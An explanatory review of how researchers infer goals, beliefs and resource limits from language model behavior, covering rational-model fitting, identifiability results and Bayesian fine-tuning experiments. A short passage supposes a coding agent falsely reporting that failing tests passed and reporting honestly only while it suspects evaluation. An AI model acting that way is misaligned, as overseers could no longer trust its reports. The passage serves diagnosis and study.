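The size of the weights also depends on the choice of units. In the simplified example, suppose the rationality parameter is 4 and both weights are 0.5. If the researchers had counted each star as two units of utility instead of one, the same choices would have given a rationality parameter of 3, with weights of 0.67 on information and 0.33 on kindness. The claim that Qwen puts more weight on information than Llama does is therefore safer than the claim that either model values information more than kindness.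 Comparisons with people are less reliable, because the human study used a different scale, from zero to three hearts.

The human version of the model applies a small penalty to negated phrases, which take more words to say. Murthy and colleagues dropped this penalty because a language model only has to give the letter of its answer. This was sensible, but it means they fitted a noisy rational model rather than a resource-rational one. The fixed list of answers is another limitation. *Comparing human and LLM politeness strategies in free production* (2025) notes that models of politeness have mostly covered a few set phrases, whereas people writing freely have many more ways to be polite. When Murthy and colleagues tried having language models write their own alternatives, the smaller ones failed to produce phrases that covered the full range of ratings.

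### How language models interpret human choices

Language models also have to infer people's goals from their actions. *Large Language Models Assume People are More Rational than We Really are* (Liu, Geng and colleagues, 2024) tested the models of that time on predicting people's choices and on inferring preferences from those choices.

Liu and colleagues tested GPT-4o's predictions on 9,831 problems in which people had chosen between gambles, such as a certain $5 or a 50% chance of $10. When GPT-4o reasoned step by step, its predictions correlated at 0.94 with always taking the gamble with the higher expected value. People's actual choices correlated with that rule at only 0.48, and with GPT-4o's predictions at 0.61. Predicting one person's choice requires naming a single gamble, which makes people look more consistent than they are, but the results were similar when Liu and colleagues asked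 what share of people would take each gamble. GPT-4o's predictions of what monkeys would choose were closer to people's actual choices than its predictions for people were.

In the second test, the models saw 47 choices and judged how strongly each one suggested that the chooser liked a particular item. Choosing one candy over two others suggests a strong preference for it. Choosing one electric shock over two others is only weak evidence of a preference for that shock, because most people would rather have one shock than two. GPT-4o's ranking of the candy choices correlated at 0.97 with the ranking people gave. People also tend to interpret others' choices as rational, so a human reviewer who agrees with a language model about someone's motives may be making the same mistake.

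Researchers do not seem to have repeated the gamble predictions on newer models without further training, but training can correct the assumption. In *Using Reinforcement Learning to Train Large Language Models to Explain Human Decisions*, Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on the same collection of human choices. Its mean squared error on held-out problems was about 0.015, roughly a tenth of GPT-4o's, although the two studies used somewhat different selections of problems. Without such training, the difficulty may persist. *Validated Behavioral Hypotheses as a Lens for Evaluating Participant Simulation* (2026) compared simulated participants with published human results and found that half of the human effects disappeared or reversed in the simulations.

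Newer reasoning models come close to maximizing expected value in their own choices. *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2 took 99% of gambles worth more on average than a sure payment and 3% of those worth less. The older GPT-4o mini took 83% and 54%. Ge and colleagues compared 20 models with 360 people on gambles chosen to bring out human departures from expected value. The leading reasoning models' choices correlated with an expected-value maximizer's at 0.86 to 1, while people's choices correlated at 0.14. Their comparisons of related open models suggest that training in mathematical reasoning accounts for much of the difference between reasoning and conversational models. If so, the models may be treating each gamble as a math problem, and their choices are poor evidence that they want money.

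### Why behavior cannot separate goals from limits

In the doubling example, only the strength of the preference was uncertain. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) showed in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that even its direction is uncertain if the researcher assumes nothing about how the agent chooses. In the softmax example, utilities of −3 for A and −1 for B with β = −1 also give A an 88% chance, because a negative β means the agent tends to choose the option it likes less.

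Armstrong and Mindermann divide an agent into a reward function R, which represents its goals, and a planner p, which turns those goals into behavior and contains all the agent's skills, biases and limits. The agent's policy π is what it does in every situation, so p(R) = π. They prove that for any policy and any reward function, some planner turns that reward function into that policy. One such planner ignores the reward function and always produces the policy. Watching the agent for longer would not help identify its reward function, because the result holds even if the observer knows the whole policy.

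Consider a chess player who usually wins but sometimes blunders. At least four explanations fit every move:

| Goal | How the player pursues it |
|---|---|
| To win | Skillfully, with some blunders |
| To lose | Almost exactly backwards |
| None | By following a fixed set of rules |
| To make exactly these moves | Perfectly |

Scientists normally reject contrived explanations because they are more complicated. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given output. A goal and planner that together produce the player's moves amount to a program for those moves, so they cannot be much shorter than the shortest such program. The explanation with no goal consists of that shortest program plus an empty reward function, which adds very little code. The fourth is almost as short, and the second only reverses the signs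 of the goal and planner in the first. None of the three is much longer than the shortest possible explanation, so a preference for simplicity cannot safely rule them out. Penalizing running time as well, as a resource-rational theory might, does not solve the problem.

Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the sensible explanation is probably longer than the contrived ones because it has to specify which moves are blunders. This is less convincing. The shortest program for the player's moves might well search for ways to win, in which case the sensible explanation would be about as short as any other. The "no goal" explanation would then include the same search without labeling winning as a goal. One could similarly split the history of the universe into empty starting conditions and a law that this exact history happens, yet simplicity is still useful in physics. The reversed explanation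 is harder to dismiss because its length differs from the sensible one's by only a few bits, and a different programming language could change the lengths by as much.

### What can narrow the possibilities

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that researchers need assumptions that do not come from observing behavior. Requiring β to be positive, for instance, rules out the reversed agent. People must already share some such assumptions, since they often agree about what others want and when others are being irrational. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) analyzes how much ambiguity remains when the researcher assumes that an agent chooses optimally or follows a version of the softmax rule.

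A wrong assumption about how errors arise can be worse than none, because it leads researchers to be confident in a wrong conclusion. The softmax rule treats errors as random, but GPT-4 usually miscounted lists of 29 letters because it was biased towards more common numbers. A researcher who applied the softmax rule to those answers would conclude that GPT-4 preferred to give the wrong count.

Resource-rational analysis could constrain the planner by supplying independent knowledge of an agent's limits. Armstrong and Mindermann considered this approach for people but thought it extremely difficult in practice, partly because it assumes that human goals are roughly the same as evolution's. Developers know much more about a language model's training and can measure how well it performs with different amounts of computation. But they face a similar difficulty, because a model may not have adopted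 the goal that its training rewarded.

Experiments can change a model's resource limits and its goal separately. R³-Bench changed the token budget and kept the goal the same. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) kept the task the same and changed what would happen if the model did it well. They first asked seven models to choose between pairs of outcomes, such as saving lives in different countries or adopting different policies. Utilities fitted to these choices predicted 94% of held-out choices. The models then wrote essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for what they were told was a competition whose sponsor would fund a specified outcome if their work won.

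If the utilities represented goals that the models pursued generally, the models should have done better work when a higher-ranked outcome was at stake. Judges who did not know which outcome was at stake preferred the work done for the higher-ranked outcome 51.2% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. The models could do better, since their work won 76.8% of comparisons when the prompt urged them to make an effort. Outcomes did have some effect, since work done for a harmful cause won only 40.5% of comparisons with work done for no stated cause.

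The models may not have believed that a sponsor would really pay, which would also explain the result. But the experiment shows that a utility function can predict choices very well without predicting effort, so it is easy to infer too much from a good fit. *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* (2026) suggests that a model may choose according to the preferences it infers the user has, which is another reason for caution. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that the results of tests for consistent choices vary with the prompt and model version, and advises against treating them as evidence of a stable utility function.

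Even experiments rely on assumptions about how an agent plans. Raising the agent's budget tests how resource limits affect its choices only if its goal stays the same, and an agent could behave differently if it recognized the test.

### A bad goal or a mistake?

Armstrong and Mindermann give an example from poker in which Alice must either call Bob's bet or fold. Her cards are strong, but Bob has been playing confidently. If she wants money and judges by the cards, she expects to win and calls. If she wants to flatter Bob by letting him win and judges by his confidence, she expects to lose and also calls. Her goals are opposite in the two cases, but her beliefs also differ, so she takes the same action. An observer could work out her goal from the steps of her reasoning if they could tell what each step represents. For a language model, that requires reading its beliefs from its activations.

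Suppose a coding agent reports that a program passed its tests when it had failed. The agent may have misread the results, or it may have learned to seek approval whether or not the program works. If it misread them, it should also report some successes as failures, and more time to check should reduce both kinds of error. An agent seeking approval should make errors mainly in its own favor, and more of them when it is unlikely to be caught. However, an agent that misreads results in a biased way could also make one-sided errors, as GPT-4 did when counting. An agent that seeks approval may also report honestly while it suspects it is being evaluated, until the evaluation is over.

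The diagnosis matters because the remedies differ. Clearer test output and more computation should help an agent that misreads results, but they could make false reports harder to detect if the agent wants approval above all else.

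## When a good fit is weak evidence

A researcher who doesn't know a system's costs can often choose values that make its behavior look optimal. In the earlier sampling example, taking one sample is best if the cost per sample is between 0.017 and 0.08, three if it is between 0.011 and 0.017, and five if it is slightly lower. Agents that take one, three and five samples pick B, the less likely option, 30%, 22% and 16% of the time. Whatever rate below 34% an experiment finds, the researcher can choose a cost that brings the model within about 4 percentage points of it, then report that the agent takes the optimal number of samples.

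But a test at two different rewards can refute the same model. If a correct answer becomes worth ten times as much, the penalty for each sample becomes a tenth as large relative to the reward. If one sample was optimal before, the agent should now draw at least five and pick B no more than about 16% of the time, whatever the exact penalty.

### The argument that rational models can fit anything

The general charge against rational models runs as follows:

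1. A rational model contains assumptions about the system's goal, its prior, its likelihoods and its costs.
2. Researchers often cannot observe these things directly, so they choose them.
3. For almost any behavior, some choice makes that behavior optimal.
4. Researchers who get a poor fit revise their choices and try again.
5. They would therefore have found a good fit whatever the system did, so the fit is little evidence for the model.

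A good fit is weak evidence for a model that would probably fit well even if it were wrong. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of being correct, and a 95% chance of fitting well if it is. If it also has a 90% chance of fitting well when it is wrong, then by Bayes' rule a good fit raises its probability of being correct to only 51%. If that 90% were 5%, a good fit would raise the probability to 95%.

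### Wald's complete class theorem

The claim that almost any behavior is optimal under some choice of assumptions has a mathematical basis. In the 1940s, the statistician Abraham Wald studied decision rules, which specify what to do after each possible observation. One rule dominates another if it does at least as well in every possible state of the world and better in at least one. Wald proved that, under broad conditions, every undominated rule is Bayesian for some prior or is a limit of such rules, a result known as the complete class theorem.

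Suppose an agent sees one flip of a coin and has to say whether the coin is fair or bent, where a bent coin lands heads 80% of the time. The agent can use four possible rules, not counting random mixtures.

| Rule | Errors if the coin is fair | Errors if the coin is bent | Best when the prior for "bent" is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always say "fair" | 0% | 100% | Below 38% |
| Say "bent" after heads and "fair" after tails | 50% | 20% | Between 38% and 71% |
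| Always say "bent" | 100% | 0% | Above 71% |
| Say "fair" after heads and "bent" after tails | 50% | 80% | Never |

An agent that ignores the coin and one that follows it can both be perfect Bayesians. The theorem rules out only an agent that treats evidence for an answer as evidence against it.

The proof can be pictured by plotting each rule as a point, with its error rate for a fair coin on one axis and for a bent coin on the other. Agents can also choose between rules at random, which fills in the space between the points. The undominated rules lie along the lower-left edge of the resulting shape, and this edge never curves inward. Each point on the edge therefore has a straight line through it that leaves the whole shape on one side, and the line's slope gives a prior for which that rule is best. When there are infinitely many possible states, some undominated rules are only limits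 of Bayesian rules. For example, the average of the data, used as an estimate of an unknown mean, is the limit of a Bayesian's estimates as the prior becomes flatter.

The theorem holds the goal fixed and lets only the prior vary. If the researcher may also choose the goal, even the backwards rule can be optimal, for an agent whose goal is to be wrong. If the researcher may also choose a penalty for looking at the coin, guessing at random can be optimal too. With equal priors, following the flip gives a wrong answer 35% of the time and guessing gives one 50% of the time, so guessing is best if the penalty is more than 0.15 of an error.

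Finding a prior that fits is therefore weak evidence, but new observations can test that prior. An agent that follows a single flip must have a prior for "bent" between 38% and 71%. Any prior in that range makes "bent" more probable than "fair" after four heads and one tail, so an agent that still says "fair" is not using Bayes' rule with a prior in that range.

### The dispute in psychology

In the early 2010s, psychologists argued about how often researchers choose assumptions to fit the data. In 2011, Matt Jones and Bradley Love objected to explaining behavior from the structure of the task alone, which they called Bayesian fundamentalism. They thought evidence about mental mechanisms had to constrain the models too.

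*Bayesian Just-So Stories in Psychology and Neuroscience* (Bowers and Davis, 2012) collected examples of assumptions that changed with the data. People tend to underestimate speed when visibility is poor, and one Bayesian model explained this with a prior that favors slow movement. The modelers acknowledged having no direct evidence for the prior. Later experiments found that people often overestimate fast speeds in poor visibility, and defenders of the model replied that a prior that rises at high speeds could also fit that result.

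In another example, researchers changed the utility function. Goalkeepers stop more penalty kicks when they wait to see where the ball goes, yet they usually jump early. The researchers argued that jumping was optimal because a goalkeeper may feel worse about conceding a goal after standing still. Bowers and Davis found this plausible. But if goalkeepers had waited, researchers could have called that optimal too, using a utility function that counts only goals.

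In *How robust are probabilistic models of higher-level cognition?*, Marcus and Davis (2013) wrote that researchers also choose which tasks to report. One model, which assumed that people apply Newton's laws to slightly blurred images, closely predicted their judgments of whether towers of blocks would fall. Marcus and Davis applied it to balance beams, which involve the same physics. The model predicted no mistakes for a wide range of beams, but children and many adults make them, for instance by counting the weights and ignoring their distance from the center.

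Marcus and Davis also showed how much a model's predictions can depend on one unexamined assumption. In a well-known study, people heard that a friend's favorite line was the fifth line of a poem and estimated the poem's length. The Bayesian model assumed that a favorite line is equally likely to come from anywhere in a poem. Marcus and Davis found that the favorite passages in an online collection were mostly first or last lines. Putting this into the model changed its predictions greatly.

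A model's fit also depends on the rule it uses to turn beliefs into choices. Suppose a speaker wants to point out a blue circle, and "circle" applies to one object in view while "blue" applies to two. A speaker who chooses words in proportion to how specific they are says "circle" two-thirds of the time, and one who always picks the more specific word says it every time. The experimental result was 67%, but participants answered by dividing $100 between the words according to how likely they were to use each, which discourages all-or-nothing answers.

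Griffiths, Chater and colleagues (2012), in *How the Bayesians Got Their Beliefs (and What Those Beliefs Actually Are)*, answered Bowers and Davis by distinguishing individual Bayesian models from the Bayesian framework. A model makes predictions that can fail. The framework is a set of tools for building models, and researchers judge it by whether it keeps leading to successful new predictions, as they do with evolutionary theory. They added that neural network models of the mind have just as many adjustable parts, which are harder to see because nobody has to write them down as priors. They also said that the aim of using optimal solutions is to explain why people behave as they do, not to show that people are optimal.

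Bowers and Davis (2012) replied that researchers do in practice treat a model's success as evidence of optimality. Frank (2013), a Bayesian modeler, acknowledged that many find such claims unfalsifiable because researchers rarely specify the problem and the model's assumptions independently.

The distinction between models and frameworks is sound, but it limits what a successful model can prove. "Language models are Bayesian" is a claim about a framework. A forecast of 2/3 for heads after seven heads in ten flips comes from a specific model. If that forecast succeeds, it supports the model's prior but doesn't show that language models are Bayesian in general. Pointing out that other models are flexible is a weaker defense, because another model's flexibility doesn't make the fit of one's own model more informative.

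The later exchange narrowed the disagreement somewhat. Goodman, Frank and colleagues (2015), in *Relevant and Robust*, replied to Marcus and Davis that their models of communication all used the same choice rule, the softmax. Marcus and Davis accepted this in *Still searching for principles*, but pointed out that Bayesian models in other areas pick the best option, match probabilities or take the median, with no general principle for deciding which. They also examined a model of how infants reason about squeaky toys, which included four hypotheses. They counted 43 hypotheses that were about equally plausible beforehand, and more than 7,500 Bayesian models that a theorist could have justified equally well.

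### Choosing the constraints afterwards

Resource-rational analysis also requires researchers to choose which operations the system can perform and how much of its limited resources each one uses. In Lieder and Griffiths's procedure, researchers who find a significant mismatch between the model and behavior refine their account of the problem or of the computational limits, then derive a new model. They may stop with a poor fit if they have made a reasonable attempt to model the constraints from the available evidence. This is better than stopping only at a good fit, but "reasonable" leaves a lot to the researcher's judgment.

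Several commentaries published with the paper took up this problem. Bates, Sims and Jacobs objected that the relevant constraint might change from study to study, such as time for decisions, storage for memory and effort for language, which invites overfitting. They proposed using the same constraint everywhere, a limit on how much information a system can carry. Davis and Marcus thought the weaker versions of the theory were empty, since whatever a brain does is constrained by its architecture. They doubted that the stronger versions could explain why people recognize hundreds of old schoolmates but forget where they parked three hours ago.

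Sanborn, Zhu and colleagues argued that resource rationality helps researchers choose between models with the same constraints but cannot determine what those constraints are. Dimov explained that measuring them is slow because every experiment involves several mental processes at once, so its results rarely isolate one.

In their response, Lieder and Griffiths agreed that identifying constraints was a bottleneck, and said their method already requires researchers to ground constraints in evidence or test them. They rejected using a single kind of constraint because a shortage of time differs from a shortage of memory. They also described optimality as a working assumption for finding mechanisms, and said its successes can show that the assumption is useful but not that people are resource-rational.

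This is a fair defense of the method, but it rules out a common inference. A researcher may assume that an agent is optimal in order to estimate its costs, but cannot then cite the agent's optimal behavior at those costs as a finding. The researcher needs to test the estimated costs on other data.

Research on language models has the same problem. One study treats the length of compressed code as the scarce resource, another the number of samples, and another the tokens in a chain of thought. These limits may all be real, but a researcher who can choose among them after seeing the behavior can fit it more easily than one who has to name the limit first. When Wurgaft and colleagues multiplied one predictor's code size by five to repair a poor fit, they learned where their estimate of complexity might be wrong, but the improved fit was not further support for the theory.

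### When a rational reading is appropriate

Sometimes the better response to a mismatch is to stop looking for a rational explanation. In *The Problem of Apparently Irrational AI*, Browning and Theunissen (2026) ask how impressive language models can behave in apparently irrational ways. They compare this to the puzzle social scientists face when people in another culture seem to act senselessly. They recommend the pragmatic and pluralist approaches social scientists developed in response, which they think also help identify behavior better explained in non-rational terms.

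GPT-4's mistakes with ciphers call for both kinds of explanation. The rational account predicted that GPT-4 would replace unlikely words with likely ones, but a small chance of error at each step was enough to explain why it made more mistakes when it had to count further along the alphabet. One could invent a penalty that made those mistakes optimal, but this would add nothing unless it also predicted something else, such as fewer mistakes when accuracy mattered more.

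### What makes a fit informative

The most direct remedy is to measure the cognitive model's assumptions separately from the behavior it is meant to explain. McCoy and colleagues did this by using GPT-2 to estimate each answer's probability. For token use, researchers can measure how accuracy rises with computation and set the penalty for each token themselves.

A good fit is also stronger evidence when the model has fewer free parameters, and Cagnetta and Christensen's predictions for urns needed none. But counting parameters misses other choices, such as which layer to steer, which checkpoints to exclude and which tasks to report. A researcher can estimate the total flexibility by fitting the model to invented behavior. If the model fits random or reversed answers nearly as well as the real ones, the original fit is weak evidence for it.

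Researchers who want to interpret a model's parameters also need to check parameter recovery. They simulate data from the model with known parameters, fit the model to that data and see whether they get the same values back, which they often don't. This could happen with the evidence term γN^(1−α), which both Wurgaft and Bigelow use. With γ = 1 and α = 0.5, it equals 4.0 at 16 examples and 5.0 at 25. With γ = 0.74 and α = 0.4, it equals 3.9 and 5.1. The two settings would be hard to tell apart using noisy data from that range, but at 400 examples the term equals 20 with the first and 27 with the second.

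The same example shows why the choice of held-out data matters. Any smooth curve fitted to behavior at 16 and 25 examples can easily predict behavior at 20. It is much harder to predict behavior at 400, which is what a developer concerned about long conversations would need.

A model should also fit better than rivals that are about as flexible, not just better than random parameters. Griffiths and colleagues argue that a rational model need not compete with a model of the mechanism, just as a theory of aerodynamics need not compete with an account of a bird's muscles. They expect a correct account of the mechanism to fit better, since it can capture departures from the ideal. That is reasonable if the aim is to explain why a behavior makes sense. But to claim that a curve fits because the system weighs evidence, researchers need to know whether a curve without that interpretation fits just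 as well.

Finally, researchers can make predictions before the results are known, which prevents them from revising the model to match. They can also run experiments that change the data or cost that supposedly causes the behavior. The table applies these tests to the main models covered so far. Its second column includes parameter recovery and other checks of fitted values.

| Model | Assumptions checked separately | Fitted parameters | Predictions for new cases | Rivals | Supposed cause changed |
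|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next-token prior (McCoy and colleagues) | Yes, with GPT-2 and web text | None | Predicted specific wrong answers in advance | Memorization, which also contributes | In the prompts, not in training |
| Bayesian with exchangeable data (Falck and colleagues) | Prompts stated that draws were independent | None for the drift test | Predicted no drift, and often failed | None needed to reject it | Amount of data in the prompt |
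| Loss against complexity (Wurgaft and colleagues) | Tasks known; complexity estimated from code | Three per map | Good on held-out combinations; some later switches mistimed | Simpler versions of the same formula | Number of tasks, training time and network width |
| Bayesian learning curve (Arora and colleagues) | Priors roughly matched known frequencies in small networks | Several per curve | Good for longer prompts in small networks | Three other curves, about equal on real models | Fine-tuning |
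| Examples plus steering (Bigelow and colleagues) | No | Four per persona and model | Good, mostly between fitted steering strengths | Same equation as a logistic regression | Examples and steering, but no contrary examples |
| Politeness trade-offs (Murthy and colleagues) | No | Weights, projected balance and rationality | Better than random parameters | No other kind of model | Instructions and feedback data |
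| Rational choice of reasoning strategy (Hu and colleagues) | No cost measured | No cost term fitted | No numerical forecast | Need to write down intermediate results | Size and rule of the puzzle, not the price of tokens |

McCoy's account has the best evidence among those tested on large commercial models, although it predicts the direction of errors better than their size. Wurgaft's formula makes much more exact predictions, and they held when researchers changed the main factors it treats as causes, but only in small networks. Falck's model did worst but may have taught researchers the most, because it had no spare parameters that could be adjusted to hide the failure.

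### Why networks allow stricter tests

Researchers can test how training data shapes a network's priors by training two copies from the same starting weights on texts that differ in one respect. Psychologists cannot raise a child again in a world where objects usually move fast to see whether the child's prior for speed changes. Researchers can also run each test on a fresh copy of the network, so that earlier tests don't affect later ones, and read the network's exact probabilities, whereas psychologists have to estimate a person's from many choices.

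Such an experiment could settle why models do well on the rot-13 cipher. McCoy and colleagues attribute this to the cipher's frequency in web text, but 13 is also the only shift for which encoding and decoding are the same operation, which might make it easier to learn. Researchers could replace the rot-13 messages in a training set with messages shifted by 12. If frequency is the cause, the advantage should move to 12. If it stays at 13, the frequency explanation is wrong or incomplete.

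They can also change the penalty for computation. In the earlier example, the best split was 2.1 units of computation for the easier problem and 2.9 for the harder one. This is also the best policy if each unit carries a penalty of 0.12 of a correct answer. If the penalty falls to 0.05, the best amounts rise to 3.0 and 6.4, so most of the extra computation should go to the harder problem. At 0.25, the harder problem should get none. A researcher who had measured the success curves could train copies of a model at all three penalties and compare their token use with these amounts, without fitting any more parameters.

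Xie et al. and Wurgaft et al. have already run tests of this kind on small networks, varying the number of concepts or tasks in the training data.

Retraining alone may not isolate a cause. A penalty on tokens might make a model worse at reasoning as well as briefer. That would change the success curves, so researchers would have to measure them again for each copy. The learning rate and the random starting weights can also affect which strategy a network adopts, so each condition needs several runs. Most researchers can't afford even one extra run for the largest models. Continuing to train an open model on altered text is cheaper, but the model has already learned from the original text. If its behavior didn't change, the theory might be wrong or the new training might have been too short.

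## Whether a model that acts Bayesian is Bayesian inside

A theory can predict a network's behavior perfectly and still be wrong about how the network produces it. In the earlier example of a coin that might be bent, three heads in a row raise the log odds for the bent coin from −2.20 to −0.79. A network could compute this change by adding 0.47 after each head, keeping its belief up to date throughout. It could also count the heads at the end and multiply by 0.47, without forming any belief before then. Both procedures give the same forecast for every sequence, so no test of the forecasts can distinguish them.

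### Many mechanisms for one behavior

Marr made the same point about cash registers, and neural networks provide real examples. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained networks on modular addition, the arithmetic of a clock face, where four hours after ten o'clock is two o'clock. Some networks learned a procedure known from earlier work, which treats numbers as angles and adds them. Others learned a less intuitive procedure that the researchers named Pizza, and some ran several procedures in parallel. Even with the same training data, small changes to the training settings or starting weights could change which procedure a network learned.

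Looking inside the network doesn't always settle the question. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a tiny network to compute XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. One way to compute it is to check that at least one input is true and that they aren't both true. Another is to check whether the first is true without the second, or the second without the first. The network had only two hidden layers of three neurons each, so they could search it exhaustively. They found 85 sub-networks that computed XOR perfectly on their own, with an average of 536 consistent interpretations each. They also tested two XOR algorithms with causal interventions, and both passed perfectly, with a total of 159 ways to match their steps to neurons.

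A successful intervention may therefore be compatible with several algorithms. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) describes the relation between algorithms and circuits as many-to-many, since one algorithm can run on different circuits and one circuit can fit different algorithms. It is unclear how serious this problem is in language models. Méloux and colleagues found more interpretations in larger networks, but fewer when a network had to learn up to four tasks at once. They also point out that researchers may not need a unique explanation if they only want to predict or control what a network does.

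### Three ways to narrow the search

A theory of behavior can still help researchers find the mechanism by identifying quantities to look for. If two prompts lead to different forecasts, the network's activations must differ somewhere, and a Bayesian theory specifies what that difference should track. For a coin with an unknown bias, it should track the number of heads and the number of flips. However, the network may not store these numbers in a form that a simple probe can read.

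Behavior also rules out some internal procedures. A network whose forecasts don't depend on the order of the flips can't be using the forgetting rule that Gupta and colleagues fitted to small models. If an assistant's recommendations keep improving over five rounds, it can't be relying on the latest round alone.

The theory also predicts that if a network chooses according to a belief, editing the activations to replace that belief will change the choice exactly when a Bayesian with the new belief would choose differently. This is a much stricter test than checking whether an edit has some effect, since almost any large change to the activations will alter the output.

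### A Bayesian flight assistant

To test a Bayesian theory in these ways, researchers need a task in which they can calculate the correct belief exactly. *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Sha and colleagues, 2025) uses one in which an assistant recommends one of three flights to a simulated user in each of five rounds, then learns which flight the user preferred. The flights differ in departure time, duration, number of stops and price. Each user has a fixed weight for each feature, chosen from −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1, and picks the flight with the highest weighted sum. Excluding the user whose weights are all zero, there are 5⁴ − 1 = 624 possible users.

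The Bayesian assistant is a program that starts by giving all 624 users equal probability. After each round, it eliminates every user who would have chosen a different flight and rescales the probabilities of the rest. It then averages the remaining users' preference weights and recommends the flight that scores best on those averages.

Suppose flights differ only in price and duration, each on a scale from 0 to 1, and two equally likely possibilities remain for the user's preferences. In the first, the user has a weight of −1 on price and 0 on duration. In the second, the weights are −1 on price and −0.5 on duration. The average weights are −1 on price and −0.25 on duration.

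| Flight | Price | Duration | Score for the user who cares only about price | Score for the user who cares about both | Score with average weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | 0.9 | −0.30 | −0.75 | −0.525 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 0.2 | −0.40 | −0.50 | −0.450 |
| 3 | 0.8 | 0.1 | −0.80 | −0.85 | −0.825 |

The Bayesian assistant recommends flight 2 and has a 50% chance of being right. An assistant that was wrongly certain of the weights −1 and −0.25 would make the same recommendation, so we cannot infer an assistant's belief from its recommendation alone.

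The Bayesian assistant matched the user's choice 58% of the time after one round and 81% after five. Gemma 2 9B, a small open model from Google, scored 37% at both points, compared with 33% for random guessing. The larger Gemini 1.5 Pro reached 51%, and human participants reached 47%.

Qiu and colleagues then fine-tuned one copy of Gemma to give the Bayesian assistant's recommendations, including the wrong ones, and another to give the true answers, the flights that users actually preferred. In the example, the Bayes-trained model would learn to recommend flight 2 to both users. The answer-trained model would learn to recommend flight 1 to one and flight 2 to the other, even though the two conversations were identical up to that point.

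The Bayes-trained model matched the user 76% of the time after five rounds, compared with 61% for the answer-trained one. The gap is surprising because a network trained on the true answers also minimizes its loss by giving each flight its posterior probability of being the user's choice. Copying the Bayesian assistant may have worked better because its recommendation is the same for every user with the same history, while a single true answer is a noisy guide to those probabilities.

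The training also carried over to other tasks. The Bayes-trained Gemma chose the right hotel 66% of the time, compared with 53% for the answer-trained one. In a shopping task with real products, the figures were 73% and 61%. In a blog post about the work, *Teaching LLMs to reason like Bayesians*, van Steenkiste and Linzen (2026) take this as a sign that language models can internalize the core principles of Bayesian inference. The transfer rules out a memorized table of flights, but it is evidence only about behavior. The original paper left the internal mechanism to future work with probes and causal interventions.

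### Four requirements for a Bayesian decision maker

Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026) did that work on the same models in *Bayesian Fine-Tuning Yields Language Models That Are as Bayesian as Their Beliefs Allow*. They set four requirements, each harder to meet than the last. The table gives the main result for each in Gemma.

| Requirement | Measure | Bayes-trained | Answer-trained |
|---|---|---|---|
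| Acts like a Bayesian | Agreement with the Bayesian assistant | 0.84 | 0.69 |
| Represents Bayesian beliefs | Divergence of the decoded belief from the assistant's (lower is better) | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| Acts on those beliefs | Balanced accuracy after an edit (0.5 means no response) | 0.77 | 0.52 |
| Turns beliefs into choices as a Bayesian does | Accuracy gained by calculating the choice explicitly from decoded beliefs (lower is better) | 0.02 | 0.09 |

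The researchers also checked whether the models' behavior changed when it should. Shuffling the earlier rounds made no significant difference to either model, as Bayes' rule requires. Making three of the user's choices random lowered both models' agreement with the assistant. When the Bayes-trained model disagreed with the assistant, it gave an average probability of 52% to the assistant's second choice and 17% to its last. The answer-trained model's errors were less orderly, with averages of 48% and 26% for the same two choices. Both models were far more decisive than the assistant, so the researchers fitted a rationality parameter before comparing probabilities. The recommendations are cleaner evidence because they need no such adjustment.

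Tsvilodub and colleagues looked for beliefs by training linear probes to read the assistant's probabilities for each feature's weight from the network's activations. They measured the error as a divergence, which is the average extra log loss from using the decoded belief in place of the assistant's. A uniform guess had a divergence of 0.62 to 0.77, depending on the feature. In both fine-tuned models, the assistant's belief before round five became readable in layers 15 to 25 of the network's 42. The probes found almost no sign of it in the original Gemma. They could also read the belief after round five, and the size of the latest update, from both fine-tuned models, though less accurately from the answer-trained one.

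Both models were Bayesian by these two tests, but they differed when the researchers changed the beliefs. For each feature, the researchers averaged the activations from the 500 training conversations in which the assistant was most confident of a preference in one direction, such as for short flights. They then mixed this average in equal parts with the activations from a new conversation and checked whether the model's recommendation changed as the assistant's would.

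The assistant's own recommendation changed in only 31% to 38% of conversations, so a model that ignored every edit would be right most of the time. To avoid rewarding this, the researchers calculated accuracy separately for conversations where the recommendation should and shouldn't change, then averaged the two. The Bayes-trained model scored 0.77. Random vectors of the same size barely affected the model, so the result was not simply due to disturbing the network. The answer-trained model scored close to 0.5, the score for not responding to the edits, even though its activations contained much of the same information.

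To test the last requirement, the researchers used the assistant's formula to calculate the best recommendation from the beliefs the probes decoded. If a network already makes good use of its beliefs, this should hardly help. Agreement with the assistant rose from 0.84 to 0.86 for the Bayes-trained model and from 0.69 to 0.78 for the answer-trained one. The answer-trained model therefore had information that would have brought its recommendations closer to the assistant's, but did not fully use it.

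Because both models started from the same weights, the researchers could move beliefs between them. Using the Bayes-trained model's averaged activations raised the answer-trained model's score on the editing test from 0.52 to 0.61. The reverse swap lowered the Bayes-trained model's score from 0.77 to 0.61. The two models seem to differ both in how good their beliefs are and in how they use them. The swap also suggests that the answer-trained model can respond to a belief to some extent, so its failure on the editing test was only partial.

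### How much the interventions establish

The editing experiment shows that being able to read a belief from a model is not enough to conclude that the model uses it. Even in the Bayes-trained model, the belief was still readable in the upper layers, but editing it there had no effect on the recommendation, possibly because earlier layers had already determined it. How well a probe could read the belief also did not predict how closely a model's choices followed the assistant's.

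The successful edits covered eight layers and 33 token positions, because changing one position in one layer did nothing. Activations averaged over 500 conversations may contain more than a belief about the user, such as a direct tendency to recommend short flights. The researchers also chose the size and location of the edits to suit the Bayes-trained model, so the edits could miss beliefs that the answer-trained model uses elsewhere.

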